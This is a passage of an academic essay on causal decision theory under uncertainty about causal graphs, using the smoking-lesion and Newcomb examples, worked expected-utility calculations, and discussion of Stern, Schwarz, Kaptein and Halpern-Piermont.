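If G stands for the whole genotype, all three arrows exist: G → S, G → C and S → C. It was therefore a mistake to treat a direct effect and a genetic one as alternatives. The gene hypothesis combined two claims, that genes affect both smoking and cancer and that smoking is harmless, and evidence for the first does not support the second. Philosophers who use smoking as a thought experiment can stipulate that it is harmless, but an investigator has to find out whether it is.

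An agent that considers only the two original hypotheses can reach a badly wrong conclusion here. In the running example, a gene test on twenty people lowered the agent's credence that smoking causes cancer from 0.60 to 0.03, though the test showed only that the gene is associated with smoking.

Suppose the agent had also considered the chain G → S → C, in which carriers smoke as often as under the gene hypothesis and smokers get cancer as often as under the direct hypothesis. It might have started with credences of 0.5 in the direct hypothesis, 0.3 in the gene hypothesis and 0.2 in the chain. The evidence from the twenty people favours the gene hypothesis and the chain equally over the direct hypothesis, by a factor of 47. Smoking causes cancer under both the direct hypothesis and the chain, so the agent's credence that it does would have fallen from 0.7 to only 0.41.

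The agent would have noticed the chain if it had listed the possible arrows and then considered their combinations. It would still have missed any cause that nobody had thought of, which is a problem with any list of candidates.

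## What should an agent do when it is unsure of the structure?

An agent often has to act before the evidence has settled which graph is right. Many causal decision theorists would have it work out how good each act would be on each graph, treating the act as an intervention, and then average the results using its credences in the graphs:

EU(act) = Σ P(graph) × Σ P(outcome | do(act), graph) × V(act, outcome)

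The outer sum runs over the graphs and the inner sum over the outcomes. V is the utility of an act together with its outcome, meaning how much the agent values the pair. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. (The rule assumes that choosing an act amounts to intervening, which some philosophers dispute.)

Suppose the agent in the running example is deciding whether to smoke. Cancer would lower its utility by 100 units, and the pleasure of smoking would raise it by 10.

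| Hypothesis | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (credence 0.6) | 10 − 20 = −10 | −8 |
| Gene (credence 0.4) | 10 − 14 = −4 | −14 |
| Weighted average | −7.6 | −10.4 |

The agent should smoke, even though it thinks smoking probably causes cancer. Its averaged prediction is that smoking adds 0.072 to the risk of cancer, so smoking is worth it if the pleasure is above 7.2.

An agent that acts on the likelier graph alone treats the direct hypothesis as certain. It expects smoking to add 0.12 to the risk, so it abstains unless the pleasure is above 12. The two methods lead to different choices only when the pleasure is between 7.2 and 12. At 10, the agent that acts on the likelier graph abstains and loses 2.8 in expected utility. Its choices are also unstable when the graphs are almost equally likely. If its credence in the direct hypothesis fell from 0.51 to 0.49, its threshold for smoking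 would drop from 12 to 0. An agent that averages would lower its threshold only from 6.12 to 5.88.

### From states to causal hypotheses

Leonard Savage's decision theory of 1954 also averages utilities, but over states of the world. It can recommend the wrong act if the agent's acts affect those states. Suppose the agent takes "I get cancer" and "I don't get cancer" as its states. Smoking leaves it 10 units better off in each, so it should apparently smoke whatever the probabilities. That reasoning is sound on the gene hypothesis, but on the direct hypothesis smoking makes cancer more likely. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, points out that telling agents to use only states they can't influence isn't enough, because an agent may not know which states those are.

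David Lewis's solution, in 1981, was to use states that he called dependency hypotheses. Each one specifies completely how the things that matter to the agent depend, or don't depend, causally on its present acts. Lewis argued that the agent can't influence which hypothesis is true, because a complete hypothesis would already describe any such influence and so would be true whatever the agent did. Brian Skyrms had proposed a similar approach in 1980, dividing up the possibilities by the factors outside the agent's influence that determine the chance of each outcome given each act.

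The philosopher Jim Joyce objected that people can't form credences about anything so specific. Lewis's theory allows them to use conditionals instead, such as "if I smoked, I would get cancer". But Ellery Eells thought conditionals would at best give the right answer for the wrong reason. For someone who accepts the gene hypothesis, the right reason is that smoking can't change their genes, and they can see this without a theory of conditionals.

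In *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Stern replaces Lewis's hypotheses with pairs, each containing a causal graph and a distribution of objective chances that satisfies the Markov condition for that graph. The agent can leave out any variable it considers irrelevant, as long as it includes every common cause of the variables it keeps. The two smoking hypotheses are pairs of this kind. If the agent thought smokers' risk on the direct hypothesis might be either 0.15 or 0.25, the direct graph would appear in two pairs.

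Judea Pearl's rule looks simpler than Stern's, because it weights each outcome by P(outcome | do(act)) and doesn't mention hypotheses. The two rules agree if the agent calculates that probability by averaging over the graphs with its current credences. They can disagree if the agent instead conditions its overall credences on the intervention, because this may change the weights of the hypotheses. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* gives an example in which an agent is certain that an act has no effect on some outcome but is unsure of the chances. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. On one, the intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1.

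The agent's credence in the outcome is 0.5. If it conditions on intervening, that credence rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis. If it conditions on not intervening, the credence falls to 0.18. If the outcome is worth 100, intervening would then seem 64 units better than not intervening, even though the agent is sure that intervening has no effect. Stern's rule keeps the weight on each hypothesis at 0.5 and values the two options equally.

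### Schwarz's objection

Stern's rule uses causal information twice, once in the hypotheses and again in treating acts as interventions. Schwarz first suggested that the hypotheses might be enough. In the smoking case, the agent could split the gene hypothesis into "the gene is responsible and I carry it", with a cancer risk of 0.24, and "the gene is responsible and I don't carry it", with a risk of 0.04. Smoking doesn't change the risk under either hypothesis, even if the agent treats smoking as an ordinary event. Averaging over these two and the direct hypothesis gives the threshold of 7.2 without treating smoking as an intervention. If the agent left the gene hypothesis whole and treated smoking as an ordinary event, the threshold would be 12.

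Schwarz withdrew the suggestion in a later post, *IDT again*, arguing that orthodox causal models can't supply the split hypotheses. If a hypothesis gives probability 1 to the agent's carrying the gene, the gene doesn't vary, so nothing can be correlated with it. The graph would then satisfy the Markov condition without the gene's arrows. Keeping them would violate Minimality, a standard requirement that forbids any arrow the Markov condition doesn't need.

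Schwarz's own example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty. The agent can take the closed box alone or take both it and a second box that contains $1,000. Lewis and Skyrms would use two hypotheses, one on which the closed box is full and one on which it is empty. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under each. But a causal model that makes the contents certain violates Minimality, so the agent is left with a single hypothesis on which the contents vary with the prediction.

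Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the agent treats its choice as an ordinary event, the expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Treating the choice as an intervention would remove the correlation, but Schwarz doubts that the agent can treat it that way, since it should expect the predictor to have foreseen whatever it decides. Stern's rule would then recommend acting on a mere correlation, which causal decision theorists want to avoid.

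The agent can avoid the problem with Minimality by averaging over settings, which combine a causal model with a context. The model keeps the arrow from the prediction to the box, and the context determines whether the box is full on this occasion. Minimality restricts the model's probabilities across all contexts, so a fixed fact in one context doesn't violate it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, define expected utility in this way:

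EU(act) = Σ P(model) × P(context) × U(the world that the act produces in that model and context)

The sum runs over all the settings. In every setting for Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. This answers the objection about hypotheses, but the agent still needs interventions, because a complete context also determines what it would ordinarily choose. To evaluate any other act, the agent has to modify the model.

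### Averaging utilities, not acts

Averaging an act's utility across the graphs is different from averaging the acts that are best on each graph. The difference matters in an example from Maurits Kaptein's *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*. A government agency finds that people who took its job training are more likely to be employed. The training may have helped them, or people with better prospects may have been more likely to sign up. If the first explanation has probability 0.6, Kaptein suggests weighting that graph's best policy by 0.6 and the other graph's by 0.4. Taken literally, this means running the programme at 60% of its full size.

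Suppose the full programme costs 5 and brings benefits worth 12 if training works. Suppose also that costs and benefits are proportional to the programme's size. With a 0.6 probability that training works, the full programme has an expected value of 0.6 × 12 − 5 = 2.2, while a programme at 60% of the size has an expected value of 1.32. The agency should therefore run the whole programme. If the benefits were worth 8, the full programme's expected value would be −0.2, and the agency shouldn't run it at any size.

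An average of actions can even be bad on every graph. Kaptein describes a case in which an action avoids a large loss only if its size multiplied by the causal effect is far enough from zero, in either direction, and the two graphs imply effects of opposite sign. Suppose the effects are 2 and −2 and the product must be more than 1 away from zero. An action of size 1 produces 2 or −2, so it avoids the loss on both graphs, and an agent that averaged utilities would choose it or something equally good. An agent that averaged an action of 1 for one graph with an action of −1 for the other would end up at zero and incur the loss on both. Kaptein presents this as a case where averaging can fail, because it may lead to an action of about zero, but that happens only if the agent averages actions rather than utilities.

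The two kinds of averaging coincide for some squared losses, including the one in Kaptein's simulations:

loss = ½(effect − a)² + λa²

Here a is the size of the action, which should match the causal effect, and λ determines how costly it is to act. If the agent is certain of graph i, on which the effect is Eᵢ, its best action is Eᵢ / (1 + 2λ). If it is unsure and gives graph i probability pᵢ, it should set the derivative of its expected loss to zero:

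Σ pᵢ(a − Eᵢ) + 2λa = 0, so a = Σ pᵢEᵢ / (1 + 2λ)

If the loss is squared error and errors are equally serious on every graph, the best compromise is the average of the best actions for each graph, weighted by the graphs' probabilities. Suppose instead that the best action is 10 on a graph with probability 0.6 and 0 on a graph with probability 0.4, but squared errors count three times as much on the second graph. The best compromise is then 3.3, while the weighted average is 6.

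### How much averaging helps

Kaptein defines averaging as making the choice that minimises the agent's expected loss, so the proof that it does so follows directly from the definition. The proof assumes that the agent's priors match the process that generates the problems. Averaging should help most when the agent is very unsure of the graph, the best act depends on which graph is true, and choosing the wrong act leads to a large loss.

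Kaptein also states a minimum for the benefit of averaging, as the product of the sensitivity of the loss, the gap between the best acts, the smaller of the two probabilities, and the probability of selecting the wrong graph. This can't be right in general. Suppose smoking gives a pleasure of 5, so that it is worse than abstaining by 7 under the direct hypothesis and better by 5 under the gene hypothesis. The formula then gives a benefit of at least 5 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8. But an agent would abstain whether it averaged or selected the likelier graph, so averaging brings no benefit.

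Kaptein ran 6,400 simulations with two variables, either of which could be the cause. Each sample had 10, 50, 100 or 500 observations. In half the runs the relationship was curved, and in the other half it was linear, with noise that grew with the size of the cause. Either the curve or the growing noise can reveal which variable is the cause. Two methods were used to infer this, one based on additive noise models and the other on comparing quadratic regressions.

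Averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103 compared with selecting the likelier graph. The reduction varied with the method and the problem:

| Simulations | Additive noise method | Regression method |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.144 | 0.062 |
| Large effects | 0.151 | 0.100 |
| Small effects | 0.137 | 0.023 |
| Acting is cheap (λ = 0.1) | 0.186 | 0.083 |
| Acting is costly (λ = 0.9) | 0.103 | 0.041 |

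Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.325 for the additive noise method. The benefit shrank by about 0.0001 for each additional observation, or roughly 0.05 between samples of 10 and 500, as the estimates of the direction became more certain.

Kaptein estimated the probabilities in these simulations by drawing 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset (resampling its observations with replacement) and taking the share that favoured X → Y. This share measures how stable a method's choice of graph is, and isn't a true posterior. If the data contained no information about direction, an agent with equal priors and equal scores would keep a credence of 0.5, but chance features of one dataset could still lead 90 of its 100 bootstrap samples to favour the same direction. Kaptein acknowledges that the bootstrap is only a heuristic, and that selecting one graph can do better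 than averaging if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

The paper's scoring also counts the penalty for acting twice. It adds λa² to the squared distance from the best action, even though the best action already takes that penalty into account. With a linear effect of 2 and λ = 0.9, the supposedly best action scores a loss of 0.46, while doing nothing scores 0.26. The averaged action is smaller than the one for X → Y alone, so the double counting gives it an advantage even when selection picks the right graph. This probably exaggerates the benefit of averaging, though it doesn't affect the argument for averaging utilities.

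### Doubt within graphs and between them

An agent that selects one graph also understates how unsure it is about the effect of its act. The variance of that effect has two parts:

Var(effect) = Σ P(graph) × Var(effect | graph) + Σ P(graph) × (mean effect on graph − overall mean)²

The first part is the agent's uncertainty about the size of the effect within each graph, averaged over the graphs. The second comes from differences in the estimated effect between graphs.

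Suppose the agent is no longer certain of the risks on the direct hypothesis. It expects smoking to add 12 percentage points to the risk of cancer, with a standard deviation of 2. On the gene hypothesis the effect is exactly zero. The overall mean is 7.2 points, and the two parts are:

- Within graphs: 0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4
- Between graphs: 0.6 × (12 − 7.2)² + 0.4 × (0 − 7.2)² = 34.6

The total variance is 37, so the overall standard deviation is about 6.1 points. An agent that selected the direct hypothesis would report a standard deviation of 2 points. If a hundred times as much observational data reduced that to 0.2 points, the variance within graphs would almost vanish, but without a test for the gene the variance between graphs would stay at 34.6. A trial that raised the credence in the direct hypothesis to 0.97 would cut the variance between graphs to about 4.

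When the graphs give only two possible mean effects, the between-graph part of the variance is p(1 − p) × (difference)², where p is the credence that one of the two is correct. In the three Gaussian graphs in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, the effect of the first variable on the last is either bc or 0, so this part is p(1 − p)(bc)², with p the credence in the graph that gives bc.

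A large variance between graphs doesn't always make it worth finding out which graph is right. If smoking gives a pleasure of 15, the agent should smoke on either hypothesis, so learning the answer is worth nothing. With a pleasure of 10, the agent would smoke without further information. If it learned that the direct hypothesis was true, it would abstain and be 2 units better off. That hypothesis has probability 0.6, so the information is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units.

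An agent that will face the same choice again can also learn by acting. Halpern and colleagues define the value of an act as its expected utility now plus the discounted value of the best later acts, given what the agent will have observed. Suppose a pill costs 2 each time, and the agent has credence 0.1 that it brings relief worth 10 every time and credence 0.9 that it does nothing. Taking the pill once has an expected value of −1. But the agent learns from one trial whether the pill works, and if it does, the agent can gain 8 on every later occasion. If each occasion counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, those later gains total 72 if the pill works, which gives an expected value of 0.1 × 72 = 7.2. Trying the pill is therefore worth −1 + 7.2 = 6.2.

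### Can preferences reveal credences in graphs?

The rule assumes that the agent has credences in causal models. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with some probabilities and utilities. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, extend this result to agents that don't know the causal model. Their axioms are, in outline:

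- Comparability: some consequences are better than others, and the agent can rank any two bets that pay a better consequence if some event happens and a worse one if it doesn't.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, ranks a at least as high as c.
- Consistency: the agent's ranking of two consequences doesn't depend on which event occurs, and it prefers to stake a prize on the event it considers likelier.
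- Standard events: there are events like the spins of a fair wheel, with every probability from 0 to 1, that are independent of the events in question.
- Precise measurement: for every event, some standard event seems exactly as likely to the agent.
- Intervention: choosing an act means intervening on a variable in the true causal model.

According to the theorem, the agent then ranks acts by averaging over causal models, as Stern's rule requires. But the proof includes the graph in the description of each event, so it doesn't derive credences in graphs from preferences defined without them. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues say they "assert" that the agent's probabilities are over causal structures.

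Preferences between acts also can't show what those credences are. An agent certain of a single model with all three arrows can predict the same risks from smoking and abstaining as the unsure agent, and would then make the same choice at every level of pleasure. Bets on the graph would distinguish the two agents, but people could settle those bets only if they could find out which graph was true.

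Precise measurement is doubtful because it nearly assumes the exact credences that the theorem is supposed to establish. If an agent can only place its credence in the direct hypothesis somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, it can't name an outcome of the wheel spin that seems exactly as likely. The pleasure needed to justify smoking could then be anywhere from 1.2 to 10.8. Consistency can also fail when someone enjoys a cigarette only if they suppose it is harmless. The agent can fix this by treating an enjoyable cigarette and a worrying one as different consequences.

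Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, derive more of the causal structure from preferences. Their agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if this person carries the gene, make them abstain". Suppose it is indifferent between making a certain person smoke and making that person smoke while also giving them cancer. Halpern and Piermont take this to show that the agent believes smoking would give that person cancer anyway. There are five axioms:

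- Cancellation: if two equally long lists of acts prescribe the same interventions equally often in every world, the agent can't rank every act in one list at least as high as its counterpart in the other, and one of them strictly higher.
- Model uniqueness: for each context, the agent takes at most one world seriously.
- Definiteness: in each world, any intervention would give every other variable some definite value.
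- Centredness: setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: the relation of one variable affecting another contains no cycles.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a causal model, a probability distribution over contexts and a utility function represent them. For the contexts the agent takes seriously, the model is unique if each intervention reveals exactly one value for every other variable. This condition fails if the agent doesn't care about some difference between worlds. For example, if an agent doesn't care about stained teeth, its preferences can't show whether it thinks smoking stains teeth.

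Halpern and Piermont adopt model uniqueness to exclude uncertainty about the mechanisms, so the agent in the running example can't satisfy their axioms as they stand. The agent also violates definiteness if worlds record only the gene, smoking and cancer. For a carrier who smokes and has cancer, the agent's credence in the direct hypothesis is 0.44. If smoking never protects anyone, the probability that abstaining would have prevented the cancer is 0.44 × 0.6, or about 0.26. Leaving aside the pleasure of smoking, the agent therefore values making this person abstain at −74. Forcing cancer as well would lower the value to −100, and preventing it as well would raise the value to 0. The agent isn't indifferent to either addition, so its preferences reveal no definite result of abstaining.

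One way around this is to add a background variable for which hypothesis is true and let the mechanisms depend on it. The agent is then certain of one large model, and its credences in the two hypotheses become part of its probabilities over contexts. This works for the smoking case because the two graphs' combined arrows form no cycle. It fails if the agent is unsure whether S → C or C → S. Halpern and Piermont's recursivity axiom applies across all worlds, so it rules out a model in which smoking affects cancer in one world and cancer affects smoking in another. Halpern and colleagues describe another 2024 theorem by Halpern and Piermont as yielding a belief over causal models, which is closer to what an unsure agent needs.

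Other researchers ask whether a single graph fits an agent's beliefs. In *Causality*, Schenone (2018) gives axioms that hold exactly when a unique causal graph matches the independences in the agent's beliefs. The unsure agent's averaged beliefs fit only a graph with all three arrows, which it doesn't believe in. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes a test by Ambuehl and Huang (2025), who ask people for all their probabilities under interventions on a set of variables and check whether one causal graph could produce them. An agent could fail such a test just because it is unsure of the graph. In the running example, a single graph of the three variables that matched the agent's predictions under every intervention on the gene and smoking would have to give a probability of 0.093 that an undisturbed person both smokes and gets cancer, but the agent's probability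 is 0.10.

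## Is the agent's own choice evidence about the structure?

If an agent learns that a stranger smokes, it has some evidence about the stranger's genes. If the agent decides to smoke, it may have the same evidence about its own genes, and perhaps some evidence about what causes cancer. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should consider such evidence when it chooses.

Their standard example is the smoking lesion, which stipulates the causal structure. Smoking is harmless, and a gene (a brain lesion in some versions) causes both smoking and cancer. The agent is certain of what the running example calls the gene hypothesis. As before, cancer lowers the agent's utility by 100 units, and the pleasure of smoking raises it by 10.

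Causal decision theory compares what the two acts would bring about. The agent's risk of cancer is the same either way, so smoking comes out better, at −4 against −14. Evidential decision theory compares how good the news of each act would be:

value(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(act, outcome)

Smokers have a risk of 0.20 and non-smokers 0.08, so smoking is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and abstaining is worth −8. On a face-value reading of the theory, the agent should abstain unless the pleasure of smoking is worth more than 12. Causal decision theorists reply that abstaining can't change the agent's genes.

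### Evidence about the gene and evidence about the graph

In the smoking lesion the agent already knows the graph, so its choice can only be evidence about whether it carries the gene. An agent that is unsure of the structure might also learn something about which graph is true:

| How the agent treats its decision to smoke | Credence that it carries the gene | Credence in the direct hypothesis |
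|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| As an observation | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| As an observation, if the gene hypothesis predicts that only 30% smoke | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| As an intervention | 0.50 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the graphs' probabilities don't change because smoking has probability 0.5 under both. In the third row, the gene hypothesis gives carriers a 0.48 probability of smoking and others 0.12. Smoking is then more likely under the direct hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis rises to (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.71.

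An agent will rarely learn much about the graph from its own choice, because it will usually have learned the same thing from other people's choices. If it had surveyed 100 people and found that 50 smoked, the Bayes factor favouring a hypothesis that predicts 50% over a gene hypothesis that predicts 30% would be about 6,100. The hypotheses that survive a large survey predict similar smoking rates, so the agent's own decision to smoke barely favours any of them over the others.

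It's different if the agent knows something about itself that the survey didn't record. Suppose a test shows that it carries the gene. If the agent treats its choice as an observation, it will update as it would after meeting another carrier who made that choice. Its credence in the direct hypothesis will be 0.48 if it smokes and 0.79 if it abstains, and its expected risk of cancer will be 0.22 if it smokes and 0.11 if it abstains. It should therefore smoke only if the pleasure exceeds 10.7 units. If it treats its choice as an intervention, its credence stays at 0.60 and a pleasure above 7.2 units is enough. The agent is certain of its genes, so the difference of 3.5 units comes entirely from treating the choice as evidence about the graph, with abstaining making it more likely that abstaining helps.

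Without the gene test, an agent that takes the evidential formula at face value has no practical reason to learn which graph is true. Smokers have the same risk on both graphs, and so do non-smokers, so the agent would abstain on either graph unless the pleasure was above 12. The agent that averages over interventions would give up as much as 1.2 units to learn which graph is true when the pleasure is 10.

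### Is deciding a way of intervening?

Glymour and Meek argued in 1994 that the two camps could agree on the rule and differ only about what an agent does when it decides. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, reconstructs the argument. Applied to the smoking lesion, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent should choose the option that would be the best news, as evidential decision theory recommends.
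2. The agent's options are decisions, and a decision is an intervention on smoking.
3. The agent's credences satisfy the Markov condition for the graph with the decision added, which is decision → smoking ← gene → cancer.
4. In that graph the decision and the gene are independent, because the only path between them runs through a common effect, smoking.
5. Deciding to smoke is therefore no evidence about the gene or about cancer, and the agent should smoke.

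An agent that thinks its genes influence its decisions will reject the second premise. It will treat smoking as an ordinary event, apply the same rule and abstain. On this view, the disagreement is about the causes of choices, and both sides can accept that an agent should do whatever it expects will leave it better off. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern finds this view attractive because causal decision theorists otherwise have to treat Newcomb's problem as a case where irrational people get rich.

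However, Stern argues that the third premise is false as it stands. The Markov condition applies to objective chances, and an agent's credences can violate it when the agent is unsure what the chances are, as the two-towns example showed.

This can make an agent's decision evidence about things it doesn't affect. Suppose the chance of deciding to smoke is 0.5 under the direct hypothesis and 0.3 under the gene hypothesis, and no gene influences the decision under either. The decision counts as an intervention under both hypotheses, but it still raises the probability of the direct hypothesis to 0.71. This doesn't happen in the last row of the table, where the intervention is treated as an operation on the model and the operation isn't assigned a probability.

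Stern proves that the problem disappears if every hypothesis gives the act the same chance, c. Let pᵢ be the agent's credence in hypothesis i, and let Y be anything that is independent of the act on each hypothesis. Then:

P(act and Y) = Σ pᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y) = c × P(Y) = P(act) × P(Y)

Stern considers two reasons why the chances might be the same. One is that people who make a genuine choice know how likely they are to choose each option. The other is that a choice is genuine only if nothing influences the person either way, so that the options have equal chances. Both conditions are demanding. A heavy smoker is hardly as likely to abstain as to smoke, and few people could state the exact chance of such a choice. Stern accepts that the conditions may be false and suggests that their failure could then become an argument against causal decision theory.

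Glymour and Meek keep the chances the same in another way, by treating interventions as merely hypothetical and giving them probability zero on every hypothesis. But an agent can't condition in the ordinary way on something with probability zero, so Stern thinks this gives up the first premise.

### When the agent is unsure whether it is intervening

In some versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent should doubt that it can intervene. If the predictor couldn't possibly be wrong, nothing could influence the choice without also influencing the prediction. Intervention may be impossible even if the predictor is fallible. Stern imagines a predictor that is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates, which has nothing to do with the agent's will. Schwarz adds that a predictor might err just because it can't see all the causes that determine the choice. The agent then can't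 intervene in the technical sense, but Schwarz thinks it may still have a real choice.

Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, argues that an agent can reasonably be partly confident that it is intervening, and that Glymour and Meek's advice doesn't cover this case. The obvious extension is to average each act's causal and evidential values, weighted by the agent's credence that it is intervening. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 95% of the time, an agent following this rule would take both boxes only if that credence were above 899/900.

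Stern rejects this average because there are different ways of failing to intervene. For example, Moriah is thinking of colouring her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but she knows the deficiency has no influence on her plans. An obsession with Halloween also makes people more likely to have yellowish skin and gets them ostracised at school, and it might be influencing her plans. She therefore has some reason to worry about being ostracised, but none to worry about fatigue. Under the simple average, she would have reason to worry about both, because it treats "not intervening" as a single possibility in which yellow skin keeps all its usual correlations.

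Stern's solution is to add the agent's intention to the graph and let the agent be unsure which arrows point into it:

EU(act) = Σ P(hypothesis) × V(intending the act, hypothesis)

Doubt about whether one is intervening thus becomes another doubt about causal structure. In the running example, the agent could divide the gene hypothesis in two. On one version the gene influences deliberate decisions as strongly as it influences smoking in general, and on the other it affects only people who smoke without thinking about it. If q is the agent's credence in the first version given the gene hypothesis, the pleasure needed to justify smoking is:

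0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × q × 12 = 7.2 + 4.8q

If the pleasure of smoking is 10, the agent should smoke when q is below about 0.58. The weights on the hypotheses don't depend on the act, so under this rule a choice can be evidence about the agent's genes but never about the graph. A known carrier should therefore smoke whenever the pleasure is above 7.2, even if it thinks its genes may be influencing its decision.

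The rule conflicts with most philosophers' view that people who enjoy smoking should smoke in the smoking lesion case. It agrees with most of them about a case of Andy Egan's, in which a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead as long as he isn't one himself, but he believes that only a psychopath would press the button, and most philosophers think he shouldn't. Stern suggests that people normally assume they are intervening, and ask whether they are only when something prompts them to. Even if the man assumes he is intervening, he has to consider whether he is a psychopath, which draws his attention to what pressing the button would reveal. In the smoking lesion, smoking is better whether or not the agent has the gene, so nothing prompts the agent to ask whether they are intervening.

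Some causal decision theorists would say that an agent that isn't intervening has no real decision to make. In the earlier work, Stern follows the philosopher Michael Dummett in answering that the agent has a reason to deliberate as long as it doesn't know what it will do and expects to do whatever it decides. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern sets out the opposing view without endorsing it. On this view, the norms of choice apply only to genuine choices, so an agent should set aside the possibility that it isn't intervening, however probable that is. The pleasure needed to justify smoking would then be 7.2 whatever the value of q. The case for this view seems weaker when the agent expects to act on its decision whether or not it is intervening, because it would be ignoring a possibility that affects how well it should expect to do.

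### When the agent already knows something about the outcome

Even when an agent is sure it is intervening, its choice can be evidence about things it can't affect. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* discusses agents that have evidence about the effects of their choices before they choose. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a smoker that his lungs will blacken. He might as well smoke, and treating his choice as an intervention gives this answer. Now suppose there is also a gene that blackens the lungs but protects against cancer. If he abstains, the gene is more likely to be what will blacken his lungs, which would be good news. The state of his lungs is a collider, so knowing it makes smoking and the gene correlated. The Markov condition then no longer guarantees that his intervention is independent of his genes.

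In another case, a burglar will choose one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random and break down its door. A reliable crystal ball shows your door lying on the ground tomorrow. If you kick it down now, the probability that the burglar chose your house is only 1 in 1,000. If you don't, he probably chose your house. Kicking down the door is therefore excellent news about which house he chose, but it has no effect on his choice.

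An agent that is unsure of the structure faces the same problem, because the probability of cancer depends on both the graph and the agent's act. Suppose the agent in the running example knows that it will get cancer. Even if its choice is an intervention, its credence in the direct hypothesis will be 0.12 / 0.176 = 0.68 if it smokes and 0.048 / 0.104 = 0.46 if it abstains. A tobacconist in this position who hoped that cigarettes were harmless would have a reason to abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't affect how harmful cigarettes are.

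Stern proposes that such an agent update on an intervention that brings about the evidence, instead of on the evidence itself. The householder would suppose that something unrelated to the kick or the burglar will knock down the door. The probability of burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether or not the householder kicks, so the householder should not kick the door and risk a hurt foot. This gives the causal recommendation in every case of this kind, but it requires the agent to act on probabilities that differ from its actual credences. After seeing the crystal ball, the householder believes a burglary is much more likely than 1 in 1,000.

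Stern defends the proposal by arguing that a chooser must treat its choice as independent of whatever it regards as settled, an idea that goes back to Frank Ramsey. But abandoning ordinary conditioning is a serious drawback, and Stern acknowledges that it may be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.

Similar problems can arise without oracles. A smoker's lungs may already be black, while the published model he relies on only has a variable for whether they will be black in future. If he simply conditions on that variable, he gets the spurious reason to abstain. Here too, he should form his beliefs by updating on an intervention, because the present state of his lungs fixes their future state whatever he does next.

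### The tickle defence

Many evidential decision theorists agree that people should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and argue that their theory recommends it. According to Ellery Eells's tickle defence of 1982, the gene can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, for example by causing a craving, so an agent that has noticed its craving learns nothing more about its genes by smoking.

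Suppose that carriers of the gene have the craving with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, and that the gene influences smoking only through the craving. When the agent notices the craving, its credence that it carries the gene rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and its risk of cancer rises to 0.20. That risk is the same whether or not the agent then smokes, so it should enjoy the cigarette. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that the craving lies on the causal path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on the craving has the same effect as conditioning on the gene.

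Some desires are harder to notice, so Eells developed a version in which the agent learns about its beliefs and desires by working out which act they favour. That knowledge is supposed to remove any remaining correlation between the agent's act and its genes.

Evidential theorists can also deny that the agent is a typical smoker. The correlation between smoking and the gene comes from people who decide in particular ways, often from habit. If everyone were unsure of their genes, valued the pleasure of smoking at less than 12, and followed the evidential formula at face value, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. Similarly, rich people throw away more expensive things than poor people do, but someone who throws away a watch to test this correlation shouldn't expect to find that they are rich. An agent should condition on everything it knows, including how it is making its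 decision.

These replies may fail if the gene influences how carefully the agent deliberates, or how much it cares about its future health, without the agent noticing. They may also fail if the gene influences whether the agent carries out its decision. In Stern's example, the predictor in Newcomb's problem anticipates both the person's inclination and whether the person will follow it, so knowing the inclination doesn't remove all of the correlation. The defence doesn't help with the fallen door either, because the correlation there comes from a common effect of the kick and the burglary, not from a common cause.

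The agent that knew it carried the gene had already conditioned on the common cause, but because it was uncertain about the graph, its choice was still evidence about which graph was true. To remove this correlation, the agent would have to know enough about its motives that, given that knowledge, its choice was equally likely on both graphs. Noticing a craving might be enough, if the craving had already provided any evidence about the graph that the choice could provide.

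### Can doing nothing be best?

Vassend argues that evidential decision theory has trouble even with ordinary choices. Suppose your computer works most of the time and you don't know how to repair it. It's best to leave it alone, and the natural explanation has two parts:

- Claim 1: leaving the computer alone won't change the probability that it works.
- Claim 2: trying to repair it will lower that probability.

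Vassend describes an abstract system, which could be a machine whose valve follows the pressure. The machine runs well only if the valve setting matches the pressure, which is equally likely to be high or low. Suppose the two match 95% of the time. If you force the valve into either position without seeing the pressure, they will match only half the time, because forcing the valve removes the arrow from the pressure to the valve. Going to the cinema removes no arrows, so the probability of a match stays at 95%. Causal decision theory can therefore accept both claims.

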